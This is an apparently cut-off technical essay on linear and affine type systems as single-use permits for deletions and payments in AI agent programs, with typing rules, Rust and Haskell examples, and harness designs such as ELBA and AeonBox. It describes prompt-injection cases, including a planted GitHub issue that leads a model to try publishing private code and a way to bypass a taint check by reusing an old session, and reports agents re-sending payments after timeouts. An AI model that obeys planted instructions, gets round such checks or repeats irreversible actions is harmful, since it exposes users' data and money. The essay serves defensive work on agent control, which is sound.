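# Linear and affine types for single-use operations in AI agent code

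## Agents that write programs, and operations that should happen only once

Some programming languages have linear and affine types, which limit how often a program may use a value. A program must use a value of linear type exactly once and a value of affine type at most once. The compiler enforces these limits by checking the code before it runs. Programmers have mostly used such types to manage memory, files and network connections, but the types can also manage permission. Suppose that deleting a file requires a permit, a value that stands for permission to perform one operation once. If permits have an affine type, the compiler rejects any program that could use the same permit for two deletions.

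This matters for AI agents because many of them now act by writing programs. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The harness supplies the model with tools, such as functions for reading a file or sending a payment. The people who deploy the agent have to trust the harness, but they have less reason to trust the model, whose output may contain mistakes or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email.

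### One call at a time, or a whole program

In the older arrangement, the model requests a single operation and waits. Varda and Pai describe the mechanics in *Code Mode*, an article for the internet company Cloudflare. The model emits a special marker, a short structured message with a tool's name and arguments, and a closing marker. The harness pauses the model, parses the message, runs the tool and returns the result as further input, and the model continues. To check whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets, an agent has to go through this cycle 20 times, and thousands of expense lines pass through the model.

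That example comes from *Programmatic tool calling*, Anthropic's documentation for a Claude feature that replaces the 20 cycles with one script. The model writes a Python program that looks up all the employees in a loop, filters the results and prints only the names of those who overspent. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Whenever it calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's software has performed the operation and returned the result to the program, not to the model. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) made an early case for letting agents act through executable Python, partly because one action with a loop in it can replace many separate calls. An agent program is code that a model writes and a harness runs in this way.

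Another reason for the change, according to Varda and Pai, is that models are trained on a great deal of real code but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. The savings depend on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens, with no change in accuracy. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, using programs left the scores unchanged and cost about 8 percent more. Single calls therefore remain in use, especially where the model must reason about each result before choosing the next step.

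When an agent writes a program, the harness receives the whole plan before the first operation runs, including loops, conditions and error handling, and can check it for safety. With single calls, the harness receives each operation just before it runs, without the one that follows. Checking is also more important for programs, because a loop can repeat a deletion a hundred times without a model or a person reviewing each one.

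### Checking before running

A type describes what kind of value something is, such as a number, a piece of text or a date. Functions also have types. A function `pay` might take an account and an amount of money and return a receipt. A type checker tests whether each function in a program receives values of the right type, without running the program. If the program passes `pay` a file name instead of an amount, the checker reports an error.

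In some languages, types also record what a piece of code does to the world around it. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use Haskell, where any code that touches files or the network shows this in its type. Their simplest example is a calculator agent whose programs must have the type of a plain integer. A malicious user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. If the model writes such a program, the checker rejects it and no files are deleted, because the program does not have the type of a plain integer.

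Their system, ELBA, works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task, the definitions it may use and the type that the finished program must have. The model writes a program and the harness checks it. If the program passes, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again. A program in ELBA can fetch one search result and then call the model for another program, which must also pass the check, so the model does not have to plan everything at once. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that does much the same with Scala and takes less than a second to check a typical program.

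This works only if the program can't bypass the checker. Languages like Haskell and Scala have features that let expert programmers do that, and both systems restrict agent programs to a subset of the language without those features. Varda and Pai prevent a different kind of bypass by running the code in a sandbox with no internet access, so it can reach the outside world only through the functions the harness provides.

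A program can be checked before it runs (static checking) or at each operation as it runs (run-time checking). Odersky and colleagues give the usual arguments for static checking: it catches errors before the program has done anything, adds no monitoring overhead while the program runs, and gives guarantees that hold for all inputs. But server responses and the outcomes of conditions aren't available before the program runs, so a static checker has to reject any program that might misbehave on some path, including programs that would have behaved well. A run-time check uses the actual values and can be more exact, but it may stop a program after it has deleted the file and before it has paid the bill.

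Real systems mix compile-time and run-time checks. In TACIT, the compiler ensures that a program accesses files only through values it has properly obtained, while the library checks at run time whether a path is inside the permitted directory.

### Which operations, and what "once" means

An agent can repeat most operations without much harm; reading a file twice, for example, wastes a little time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, single out operations with external side effects: payments, messages, changes to credentials and lasting changes to data. Agents already make payments on a large scale. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, cite more than 75 million transactions within 30 days for one protocol, x402.

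The harm from repeating an operation depends on the operation. A second payment takes the money again, and a second message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it. A one-time credential, such as a login code, is meant for one use, so a second use is either an error or a sign that someone has copied the code. A second attempt to delete a file usually has no effect because the file is already gone, and it does damage only if something has created a new file under the same name in the meantime.

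The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tool makers label tools that destroy data and tools that are idempotent, meaning that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, because a dishonest or careless tool maker can apply them wrongly. They can help a developer decide which operations to limit, but the developer needs another mechanism to enforce the limit.

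"Only once" can mean that an operation happens at most once, so that a supplier is paid once or not at all. More strictly, it can mean exactly once, so that the supplier does get paid. A further requirement is that the operation act on the right target. A program that deletes `report.txt` when the user meant `report.tmp` has deleted exactly one file, but the wrong one. Payment credentials in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, one of the four protocols that Jiang and colleagues analyse, address this last requirement by fixing the amount, currency, merchant and checkout session for which they are valid.

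The gap between at most once and exactly once is an old problem in computer networks. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a system at Xerox that let a program on one machine call a procedure on another. If the call returned, the procedure had run exactly once. If the call failed, the procedure had run once or not at all, and the caller could not tell which, because a crash before the work looks the same to the caller as a lost reply after it. Thurlow (2009), in *RPC*, an internet standards document, also warns that a caller that receives no reply cannot assume that the procedure did not run. Under the stricter exactly-once guarantee, as defined in lecture slides from the University of Washington, a call never reports failure.

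The standard remedy requires support from the receiver. The caller sends the same identifier with the original request and every retry, and the receiver records the identifiers it has handled. The payment company Stripe calls this identifier an idempotency key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any later request with the same key. The caller can then retry after a broken connection without paying twice.

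### Three short programs

Suppose a user lets an agent delete one file, `report.tmp`, and make one payment of $500 to a supplier. The harness offers the functions `delete` and `pay`, along with some harmless ones. The model might write any of the programs below.

The plain program deletes and then pays:

```
delete("report.tmp")
pay(supplier, 500)
```

The retry program pays again if no answer arrives in time:

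```
try:
    pay(supplier, 500)
on timeout:
    pay(supplier, 500)
```

The branching program makes sure that a backup exists before it deletes:

```
if exists("backup/report.tmp"):
    delete("report.tmp")
else:
    copy("report.tmp", "backup/report.tmp")
    delete("report.tmp")
```

The plain program and the branching program should both pass. The branching program contains `delete` twice, but each run takes only one branch and deletes the file once.

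The type checker should reject the retry program. A timeout leaves open whether the first payment went through, and if it did, the retry would bring the supplier's total to $1,000. The program sends no idempotency key that would let the receiver recognise the second request as a copy. The downside of rejecting the program is that the supplier gets nothing if the first request never arrived. Rejection ensures that the payment happens at most once, but not exactly once, which the program could not have ensured by itself anyway.

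Agents commonly retry calls in this way. Anthropic notes that when a tool has not answered within about four minutes, the call raises a timeout error inside the running program, and Claude "typically retries the call". Xu and colleagues tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, each with several kinds of uncertain outcome. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 46.0 percent of runs after a timeout and in 58.0 percent after a lost acknowledgement. In those trials the agent made a new request, whereas the retry program has the repetition written into it from the start. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and it would be sound if the request only read a database.

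An ordinary type checker accepts all three programs, because each `delete` receives a path and each `pay` receives an account and an amount. The type of `pay` does not change after a call, so the checker accepts the second call too. Counting how often each operation appears in the code would not be enough either, because `pay` appears twice in the retry program and `delete` appears twice in the branching one. To tell these programs apart, a checker has to follow each possible execution path and track what has already been used along it.

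There are three main positions on what a harness should do about this. The one that applies most directly to the retry program is to require a permit of linear or affine type for each call to `delete` or `pay`, so that the checker rejects any program that could use one permit twice. Zhou and colleagues name linear types and "one-shot authorizations" as possible extensions of their own system. Odersky and colleagues would use types to control what an agent program may access, through capabilities, which are unforgeable values that let their holder act on something any number of times. Xu and colleagues would count while the agent runs, using a ledger, which is a durable record, kept outside the agent program, of the authorizations the agent has already used.

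## How a linear or affine type checker counts uses

The rules for tracking uses along each path come from logic. In linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, a proof must use each assumption exactly once, whereas a proof in ordinary logic can use an assumption any number of times. *A taste of linear logic* (Wadler, 1993) compares the assumptions of ordinary logic to truth, which can be reused, and those of linear logic to food, because someone who has baked a cake can eat it only once.

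Proofs and programs have the same structure. A proposition corresponds to a type, an assumption to a variable, and a proof to a program. A proof that uses an assumption twice corresponds to a program that uses a variable twice, so a logic that forbids double use also provides a type system that forbids it.

Philip Wadler took this step in 1990 with *Linear types can change the world!* to make programs more efficient. As Wadler explains in *Linear Logic*, an annotated list of papers, a program cannot duplicate a value of linear type, so it can safely overwrite an array in place instead of making a changed copy. This is safe because no other part of the program still holds the old array. Permits depend on the same restriction, but a copied permit would lead to a second payment rather than a corrupted array.

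### Copying an assumption and ignoring one

Ordinary logic has two rules that together let a proof use an assumption any number of times, including zero. Contraction lets a proof copy an assumption, so if B follows from two copies of A, it also follows from one. Weakening lets a proof ignore an assumption, so if B follows without A, it also follows with A added. Logicians call these structural rules because they concern the list of assumptions and not any particular proposition. In a program, contraction lets a variable be used more than once, and weakening lets it go unused.

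| Type system | Contraction (copying) | Weakening (ignoring) | Uses of each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | any number |
| Affine | no | yes | at most one |
| Linear | no | no | exactly one |

The contraction rule would let an agent program pay twice with one permit, and both affine and linear systems remove it. Weakening would only let the program skip the payment. A system that removed weakening but kept contraction would require a program to use each value at least once, but it would not prevent a double payment.

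No practical language removes these rules for every value, since programs often need the same file path or amount in several places. Wadler's version of linear logic therefore has both linear and unrestricted assumptions, and applies contraction and weakening only to the unrestricted ones. In the running example, the permits are linear or affine, and the path, supplier and amount are unrestricted.

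### The typing rules

A type checker works with statements like this one:

```
d : DeletePermit, p : PayPermit  ⊢  t : Bool
```

The context, to the left of `⊢`, lists the variables that the code may use, with their types. The code itself, `t`, is to the right, followed by the type of its result, `Bool`, whose two values are true and false. The statement means that `t` produces true or false if it has a delete permit `d` and a payment permit `p`.

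The letters Γ and Δ stand for contexts, which may be empty, and A, B and C stand for any types. "Γ, Δ" joins two contexts that have no variable in common. Only permits need counting, so the contexts below leave out unrestricted variables, which every part of the program may use.

Each rule has its conditions above a line and its conclusion below. The rule for variables has no conditions:

```
x : A  ⊢  x : A
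```

Code can use `x` only if `x` is in its context. In a linear system, `x` must be the only variable in that context, because any other variable would go unused.

The rule for functions is:

```
Γ, x : A  ⊢  t : B
─────────────────────
Γ  ⊢  λx. t : A ⊸ B
```

The function `λx. t` takes an argument `x` and returns `t`. `A ⊸ B` is the type of linear functions from A to B, which Wadler reads as "consume A yielding B". Consuming a permit means using it in a way that makes it unavailable afterwards. The checker adds `x` to the context of the function's body, so the body must consume `x` once.

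The rule for application, which means calling a function `s` with an argument `t`, is:

```
Γ  ⊢  s : A ⊸ B        Δ  ⊢  t : A
────────────────────────────────────
Γ, Δ  ⊢  s(t) : B
```

The checker must split a call's context into Γ, for the function, and Δ, for the argument. A permit in Γ cannot also be in Δ, because one run of the call can run the code in both parts, and a permit available to both could be used twice.

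The rule for conditionals is:

```
Γ  ⊢  s : Bool        Δ  ⊢  t : C        Δ  ⊢  u : C
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ, Δ  ⊢  if s then t else u : C
```

The condition `s` runs first and then one of the branches runs, so the checker splits the permits between the condition and the branches. The branches `t` and `u` share Δ because each run takes only one of them. Wadler uses money to illustrate the difference between splitting and sharing. If a pizza and a cake cost ten zlotys each, someone with ten zlotys can buy either one but needs twenty to buy both. Application is like buying both, while the branches of a conditional are like the choice between the pizza and the cake.

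*Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional Programming Settings* (Bagrel, 2025) treats running one statement after another as a call to a function that takes the results of both statements and returns the second one. The type checker therefore splits the context between the two statements, as it does for any other application.

### Checking the three programs

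With permits, `delete` and `pay` each take one extra argument. Suppose that `delete` returns a value of type `Unit`, which carries no information, and that `pay` returns true if an answer arrives in time and false if it doesn't. Without the path, the supplier and the amount, their types are:

```
delete : DeletePermit ⊸ Unit
pay    : PayPermit ⊸ Bool
```

The harness mints one permit of each type, `d` and `p`, and passes them to the agent program. To mint a permit is to create a new one, and only trusted code may do so. The plain program becomes:

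```
delete(d, "report.tmp")
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

The checker can build up its type in five steps:

```
1.  d : DeletePermit  ⊢  d : DeletePermit          (variable)
2.  d : DeletePermit  ⊢  delete(d) : Unit          (application)
3.  p : PayPermit  ⊢  p : PayPermit                (variable)
4.  p : PayPermit  ⊢  pay(p) : Bool                (application)
5.  d : DeletePermit, p : PayPermit
        ⊢  delete(d); pay(p) : Bool                (sequence)
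```

In steps 2 and 4, the functions `delete` and `pay` need no permits of their own, so the whole context goes to the argument. In step 5, the context splits, with `d` going to the first statement and `p` to the second. The program passes both an affine and a linear check.

In the retry program, the timeout is one of two possible results of the first payment, so the program is a conditional:

```
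if pay(p, supplier, 500):
    true
else:
    pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

The checker must split a context that contains `p` between the condition and the branches. If `p` goes to the condition, the first payment passes, but the branches have an empty context. For the `else` branch, the checker would then need to establish

```
⊢  pay(p) : Bool
```

The application rule then requires `⊢ p : PayPermit`, which no rule can produce because the context is empty and the variable rule requires `p` to be in it. If `p` goes to the branches instead, the condition fails for the same reason. These are the only two ways to split a single permit, so the checker rejects the program.

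An affine checker accepts a version of the program with two permits, one for the condition and one for the `else` branch. Contraction would let a single permit replace both, so the original program would pass. The program cannot make a second permit itself, but a harness could issue two payment permits for a user who accepted the risk of paying twice.

The branching program deletes the file in both branches:

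```
if exists("backup/report.tmp"):
    delete(d, "report.tmp")
else:
    copy("report.tmp", "backup/report.tmp")
    delete(d, "report.tmp")
```

Here the condition and the call to `copy` need no permits, so `d` is free for the branches:

```
1.  ⊢  exists(...) : Bool
2.  d : DeletePermit  ⊢  delete(d) : Unit
3.  d : DeletePermit  ⊢  copy(...); delete(d) : Unit
4.  d : DeletePermit
        ⊢  if exists(...) then delete(d)
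           else (copy(...); delete(d)) : Unit      (conditional)
```

The variable `d` appears twice in the code but only once in the context of step 4, because the branches share it.

This program makes no payment, so the permit `p` is left over. An affine checker accepts the program because weakening allows an unused `p` in the context. A linear checker rejects it unless the harness supplies only `d` or the program returns `p`. A linear checker would also reject a program that deletes the file in one branch and does nothing in the other, since both branches must consume the same permits. This strictness is one reason to give agents affine permits.

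A practical checker can avoid trying every split by going through the code in order with a set of unused permits and removing each permit where the program consumes it. At a conditional, it starts both branches with the same set. After the conditional, an affine checker keeps the permits that neither branch has consumed, while a linear checker reports an error if the branches have consumed different ones. In the retry program, the set is already empty when the checker reaches the second `pay`.

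### Why a program cannot disguise a permit as an ordinary value

Since programs may copy unrestricted values, a program that could turn a permit into an unrestricted value could then spend it twice. Linear logic marks unrestricted types with an exclamation mark, so `!A` is the type of A values that a program may copy or ignore. The rule for creating them is strict:

```
[Γ]  ⊢  t : A
───────────────
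[Γ]  ⊢  !t : !A
```

The square brackets mean that every variable in the context is unrestricted. Code that uses a permit has that permit in its context, so the rule does not apply to the code's result.

Bagrel works through a failed attempt to write a function that takes one value of type T and returns a pair of them. Each half of the pair requires a T, so the pair requires two in its context, but the function's argument supplies only one. The same attempt succeeds if the argument has type `!T`, because contraction applies to it.

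Smeding and Keller's lecture slides, *Linear type systems*, explain that a linear data structure may contain ordinary values, but an ordinary data structure may not contain linear ones. Otherwise a program could copy a list of permits and use every permit twice, once from each copy. A list of permits must therefore be linear or affine itself, and so must any function that captures a permit from its surroundings. These restrictions rule out some common ways of writing loops and callbacks.

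### What the check guarantees, and on what conditions

A type system is sound if every program that passes the type checker behaves as its types specify. For permits, soundness means that no run of an accepted program uses the same permit for two operations, regardless of the program's inputs or the branches it takes.

The proof goes through the program's run one step at a time. To call the function `λx. t` with a permit, the computer in effect replaces `x` with the permit inside `t`. Since `x` occurs at most once on any path through `t`, the permit ends up in at most one place on each path, and the resulting program still obeys the typing rules. The same reasoning applies to every later step. Wadler shows that in linear logic only the replacement for types marked with `!` can duplicate a variable.

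*Unifying Linearity and Dependency Analyses* (2023) proves a similar result for a language in which a running program looks up the values of variables in a table. If a function's type marks its argument for a single use, the program looks up that argument at most once. Bagrel used the proof assistant Coq to check the soundness of a system for "destinations", empty memory cells that a program may fill only once.

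Even a linear type cannot ensure that the operation happens if the program crashes or runs forever. Wadler points out that in a language with general recursion, where a function can keep calling itself, some well-typed programs never finish. For such runs, linear and affine types both guarantee only that the operation is used at most once.

The proofs apply to small, idealised languages. For an agent harness, the guarantee also depends on three conditions.

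The program must not be able to forge permits. Permit types need a private constructor, so that only trusted code can create permits, and the program must not be able to build one from text or saved data. Every route to the operation must also require a permit. For example, if the harness provides a general function for sending network requests, a program may be able to pay the supplier without calling `pay`.

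The checker does not verify that the code behind `pay` matches its declared type, so the library must never copy permits or otherwise do more with them than their types suggest. If that code responds to a timeout by sending the payment again, the supplier may receive $1,000 even though the program used its permit correctly.

Finally, the language must not let programs bypass the type checker. Haskell's `unsafeCoerce`, for instance, lets a program treat a value as if it had a different type, so it could make a permit copyable. A harness has to keep such features out of agent programs, as ELBA and TACIT do.

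### Multiplicities

The rules so far sort variables into linear and unrestricted ones. Some languages attach a number to each variable instead, called a multiplicity. Idris 2 is a research language with three of them, which *Idris 2* (2021) defines as follows:

- 0: the program does not use the variable at run time.
- 1: the program uses the variable exactly once at run time.
- ω (omega): the program may use the variable any number of times.

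Linear Haskell, an extension of Haskell, has the multiplicities 1 and ω. According to *Linear Constraints* (2026), its checker records a multiplicity for every variable, and each function's type includes the multiplicity of its argument. The linear function type `A ⊸ B` is written `A →₁ B`, and the ordinary function type is written `A →ω B`.

To check a program, the compiler does arithmetic with these numbers. It adds up the uses in parts of the program that can both run, so 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = ω. There is no 2, because the checker only needs to know whether a program has exceeded a limit of one. When the program passes a value to a function, the checker multiplies the uses by the multiplicity of the function's argument. With π (pi) standing for any multiplicity, the application rule becomes:

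```
Γ  ⊢  s : A →π B        Δ  ⊢  t : A
─────────────────────────────────────
Γ + π·Δ  ⊢  s(t) : B
```

In the retry program, the condition uses `p` once and the `else` branch uses it once more. The total is 1 + 1 = ω, but the harness supplied `p` with multiplicity 1, so the checker rejects the program. The checker does not add the counts from the two branches of a conditional, so the count for `d` in the branching program stays at 1.

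The multiplication catches some errors that counting appearances would miss. Suppose a program passes `p` to an ordinary logging function. The variable appears once, but the function may use its argument any number of times, so the checker counts ω · 1 = ω uses and rejects the program.

Multiplicity 0 is for information that only the checker needs, such as a proof that a payment is within the user's limit. *Builtin Types viewed as Inductive Families* (2023) explains that the compiler erases these values, so they cannot affect what the program does when it runs. The paper gives an example of an error in which a function returns an argument of multiplicity 0. Idris 2 rejects the function because returning the argument counts as a use.

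Neither language has a multiplicity for "at most once". Quantitative Type Theory, the theory behind Idris 2, allows other sets of multiplicities, but Idris 2 fixes these three. A library can approximate an affine permit by providing a function `discard : PayPermit ⊸ Unit`, which consumes the permit without making a payment. The program must then call `discard` on every path that does not make the payment.

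### Linear functions and unique values

In Linear Haskell, linearity is a property of functions, not of the values they receive. *Linearly Qualified Types* (2021) defines a function `f` as linear if consuming the result `f(u)` exactly once also consumes the argument `u` exactly once. How a program consumes a value depends on the value's type. It consumes a number by evaluating it, a pair by taking it apart and consuming both components, and a function by applying it once and consuming the result.

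This definition covers what `f` does with its argument, but not what the rest of the program does with the same value. Suppose the harness offered a function that simply returned a new permit:

```
let p = newPayPermit()
pay(p, supplier, 500)
pay(p, supplier, 500)
```

If `p` is an unrestricted variable, this program passes the type checker. Linear Haskell and Idris 2 both allow a program to give an unrestricted value to a linear function, which is normally harmless and convenient. Here, each call to `pay` consumes its argument once, so the checker accepts both calls and the supplier receives $1,000. *Linear Constraints* warns that a linear function is not guaranteed to have the only pointer to its argument.

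A value is unique if only one reference to it exists. *Linearity and uniqueness* (Marshall, Vollmer and Orchard, 2022) distinguishes this from linearity, which restricts what a program may do with a value in the future, while uniqueness guarantees that the value has not been copied in the past. An unrestricted value can become linear from some point on, but it cannot become unique, because copies may already exist. A program can safely give up the guarantee and treat a unique value as unrestricted.

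The language Clean has unique types. A Clean program may copy a unique value, but neither copy is unique afterwards. If `pay` required a unique permit, it would accept neither copy of a copied permit. Clean programs can also discard unique values, so a unique permit would behave like an affine one.

Marshall and colleagues point out that linearity and uniqueness coincide in a system without unrestricted values, since a value that can't be copied never has a second reference. Wadler's 1990 system had unrestricted values but kept them almost entirely separate from linear ones, so a linear value still had only one reference. Systems closer to Girard's logic lost this property because they let unrestricted values become linear.

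For a permit, no copies may exist at the start and the program must not make any later. A Linear Haskell library can ensure both by handing the permit to a callback, a function that the program supplies and the library calls:

```
withPayPermit : (PayPermit ⊸ Ur B) ⊸ Ur B
```

The function `withPayPermit` mints a new permit, passes it to the callback and returns the callback's result. No other reference to the new permit exists, and the callback cannot copy it because the callback is linear. Wadler's general principle is that if a linear variable ever holds the only pointer to a value, it will continue to do so. In *A taste of linear logic*, the function that creates an array likewise passes it to a callback. When the callback finishes, the function frees the array and returns only the other results.

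`Ur`, short for "unrestricted", is Linear Haskell's version of the exclamation mark. Without it, the callback could return the permit itself, and the program could then store the permit in an unrestricted variable and use it twice. `Ur` prevents this because the checker rejects any callback that tries to put a linear value inside it.

One gap remains: a program could call `withPayPermit` twice and receive two permits. An agent harness should therefore keep this function to itself and treat the whole agent program as the callback. It would require the model to write a function of the type

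```
DeletePermit ⊸ PayPermit ⊸ Ur Result
```

and would call that function once with newly minted permits. This suits ELBA, where the harness already tells the model which type its program must have.

### How five languages enforce the rule

Rust is the most widely used of the languages with such types. Smeding and Keller classify its types as affine, combined with a system of ownership. When a Rust program passes a value to a function, the value moves to the function, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Numbers and other types marked `Copy` are exempt. A permit type only has to leave out that mark, and a private field prevents code in other modules from creating permits:

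```
pub struct PayPermit { _private: () }

pub fn pay(permit: PayPermit, to: &Account, amount: u64) -> bool
```

The `&` in `&Account` means that `pay` only borrows the account, so the program can use the account again. `pay` must take ownership of the permit, because if it only borrowed the permit, the program could pass it the same one repeatedly. The permit's type must also not implement `Clone`, Rust's mechanism for explicit copies. If the program never uses a permit, Rust drops it without an error when its variable goes out of scope.

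Move is a language for programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain. A type's declaration lists its "abilities", such as `copy` and `drop`, which determine what other code may do with its values. A permit type with neither ability is linear, and one with `drop` but not `copy` is affine. Only the module that defines a type can create its values or take them apart. A verifier checks these limits again in the compiled code, so an attacker cannot evade them by writing that code by hand.

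Austral is a small language designed around linear types. Every type is either free or linear, and the compiler rejects a program that leaves a linear value unconsumed. In Austral, Rust and Move, the limit on uses is part of the type, so a program can never hold a permit as an unrestricted value. These languages don't need a callback to keep a permit unique, but the harness must still control who can create one.

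| Language | Where the limit belongs | Can a program drop a permit silently? | Escape hatches to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | the type | yes | `unsafe` code |
| Linear Haskell | the function's argument | no | `unsafeCoerce` and similar functions |
| Idris 2 | the function's argument | no | `believe_me`, `assert_linear` |
| Move | the type | only if the type has `drop` | functions built into the platform |
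| Austral | the type | no | modules marked as unsafe |

The branching program, which receives a payment permit and never spends it, type-checks without changes in Rust, and in Move if the permit type has `drop`. In Linear Haskell, Idris 2 and Austral, the model would have to add a call to `discard` or return the permit to the harness.

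## The case for rejecting the program before it runs

When a type checker rejects a program for using a permit twice, the file still exists and the money is still in the account, so the harness can try a corrected program from the original state. A run-time check that blocks the second payment stops the program after it has deleted the file and made the first payment, with the task half finished.

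The static check also covers paths that rarely run. The retry program pays twice only if the first request times out, so a developer could test it a hundred times on a good connection without seeing the fault. The type checker finds the fault without a timeout because it examines the `else` branch like any other code. Testing every path is seldom possible. A program with 20 conditionals in a row has 2²⁰ paths, more than a million, but the checker needs only one pass through the code.

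Other safeguards depend on someone's memory or attention. A programmer can prevent double spending with a lock, which makes other parts of the program wait their turn, but has to remember to use it everywhere it matters. People who approve operations one by one stop reading them. Fonseca's *AeonBox* quotes a figure from Anthropic that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Fonseca also doubts that a second model makes a reliable reviewer, because it has learned from much the same data as the first and may fail in the same cases. A type checker applies fixed rules, so an instruction planted in a web page can't change which programs pass, even if it changes the program the model writes.

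People also have little code to review. They must read the types of `delete` and `pay` and the trusted code behind them, but not the programs that use them. An agent may write a new program every few minutes, so this saves a lot of work.

### A permit interface in Rust

In a Rust harness, the permit types go into a trusted module, along with the function that mints them:

```
mod harness {
    pub mod ops {
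        pub struct DeletePermit { _private: () }
        pub struct PayPermit { _private: () }

        pub(super) fn mint() -> (DeletePermit, PayPermit) {
            (DeletePermit { _private: () }, PayPermit { _private: () })
        }

        pub fn delete(permit: DeletePermit, path: &str) { ... }
        pub fn pay(permit: PayPermit, to: &Account, amount: u64) -> bool { ... }
    }
}
```

The agent program goes in a module outside `harness`. Code there can refer to the permit types but can't create or copy permits, and only the harness can call `mint`, which is marked `pub(super)`. Like `pay`, `delete` takes its permit by value, so a call uses up the permit.

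The harness mints one permit of each type and passes both to a function called `run`, which the model writes. This version deletes the file and then retries the payment:

```
pub fn run(d: DeletePermit, p: PayPermit, supplier: &Account) {
    delete(d, "report.tmp");
    if !pay(p, supplier, 500) {
        pay(p, supplier, 500);
    }
}
```

The Rust compiler rejects it with this error, slightly shortened here:

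```
error[E0382]: use of moved value: `p`
  |
1 | pub fn run(d: DeletePermit, p: PayPermit, supplier: &Account) {
  |                             - move occurs because `p` has type
  |                               `PayPermit`, which does not implement
  |                               the `Copy` trait
3 |     if !pay(p, supplier, 500) {
  |             - value moved here
4 |         pay(p, supplier, 500);
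  |             ^ value used here after move
```

From the message, the model can see both payments and why the second is an error. Idris 2 reports the same kind of mistake more tersely, as "There are 2 uses of linear name x". Rust would also reject a single call to `delete(d, ...)` inside a loop that can repeat, because the first iteration would use up the permit.

As in any language, the harness must also block ways around the permit. Rust's standard library has a function for deleting files, `std::fs::remove_file`, that needs no permit, so the compiled program has to run in a sandbox. A compiler setting bans `unsafe` code from the agent program, but Khan points out in *Token Budgets* (2026) that the ban does not cover the libraries a program uses. A typical Rust agent project depends on more than 100 libraries, so the harness, not the model, should choose which ones are available.

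Some agent harnesses already have much of this interface. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness written in the language Lean that creates an unforgeable token for each thing an agent may do, such as working in a certain directory. Every function that touches files or the network takes a token as an argument, so a program without the right token cannot express the call. But a program may use the same token any number of times, so these tokens are capabilities, not permits. ELBA also hides the constructors of some types from agent programs, and Zhou and colleagues leave one-shot authorizations to future work.

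### Permission that changes as the program runs

A permit for one operation is the simplest case. Often what a program may do next depends on what it has already done, so its permission has to change as it runs. Swamy, Chen and Chugh (2010) used affine types for this in *Enforcing Stateful Authorization and Information Flow Policies in FINE*, long before anyone applied them to AI agents. FINE is a programming language for code that guards access to data. Its main test case was a server for academic conferences, where authors may submit papers until the deadline and reviewers may then review the papers assigned to them.

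The server keeps a list of facts, `s`, which includes the current phase of the conference and each person's role. A separate value, of type `StateIs s`, serves as proof that this list is up to date. The type is affine and has a private constructor. When the chair closes submissions, the program calls a function that consumes the `StateIs s` value and returns a new list, `s'`, along with a value of type `StateIs s'`. The program may still hold the old list, in which submissions are open, but it no longer has proof that the list is current, so the type checker rejects any code that relies on that list to submit a paper.

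Only the vouching value is affine. The list is an ordinary value that the program can read any number of times. Swamy and colleagues separated the two because programming with affine values is awkward. Another of their test programs, an email client, uses affine values more like permits, as capabilities that restrict sensitive operations such as sending a message.

They also proved that a well-typed FINE program uses each affine value at most once. In their mathematical model of a running program, reading an affine value deletes it from memory, and the proof shows that a well-typed program never gets stuck looking for a deleted value. Checking was quick enough for practical use. Eight test programs totaling 2,222 lines took less than 18 seconds in all on a desktop computer of the time, and an automatic solver handled the 195 logical conditions involved.

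FINE depends on the interface being written correctly. If whoever writes it forgets to declare a credential type private, programs can forge credentials and the type checker will still accept them. The developer of a harness could make the same mistake with `PayPermit`. Permissions that run out also have a history outside programming languages. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorizing the actions of AI agents, cites earlier work on consumable credentials and on managing digital rights with linear logic.

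Fonseca's 2026 harness, AeonBox, applies the technique to an AI agent. The agent has no terminal and can act only through a library for GitHub. The library is written in Aeon, a research language with liquid types, which are types with a logical condition attached. For example, the function `divide` can require a nonzero divisor. The checker then rejects a program that divides by whatever number the user enters, but accepts it if the program first checks that the number isn't zero and divides only in that case.

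In Fonseca's example, AeonBox enforces the rule that a program may not post in public after reading a private repository. The library tracks this with a session, a value of linear type. Reading a repository consumes the session and returns a new one, which is tainted if the repository is private or the old session was tainted. The function that creates a public issue (a post in a project's list of bugs and requests) accepts only an untainted session.

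In the example, a user asks the agent for the most urgent issue in a project. One of the issues contains a planted instruction to publish private code, and the model obeys it. The program it writes reads the user's largest private repository and tries to put the contents into a new issue. With each session under its own name, the program comes down to this:

```
let (data, s1) = read_all_data(s0, private_repo)
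create_issue(s1, "Title", data)
```

The checker rejects the second line because `s1` is tainted. This is the work of the liquid type, and by itself it would be easy to get around. The original session, `s0`, was untainted, so the program could go back to it:

```
let (data, s1) = read_all_data(s0, private_repo)
create_issue(s0, "Title", data)
```

The condition on `s0` is true, so a checker with liquid types alone would accept this version. Adding linear types makes the checker reject it, because `read_all_data` has already consumed `s0`. The program can continue only from the latest session, just as a FINE program can rely only on the latest list of facts.

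As with permits, the protection fails if an agent program can create its own sessions. After reading the private data, the program could make a fresh, untainted session and use it to publish the data. AeonBox therefore leaves creating sessions to the harness, which also tracks them at run time between one agent program and the next. Fonseca presents the design and this one example but doesn't measure how many attacks AeonBox stops or how much useful work it allows.

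### Runaway spending in practice

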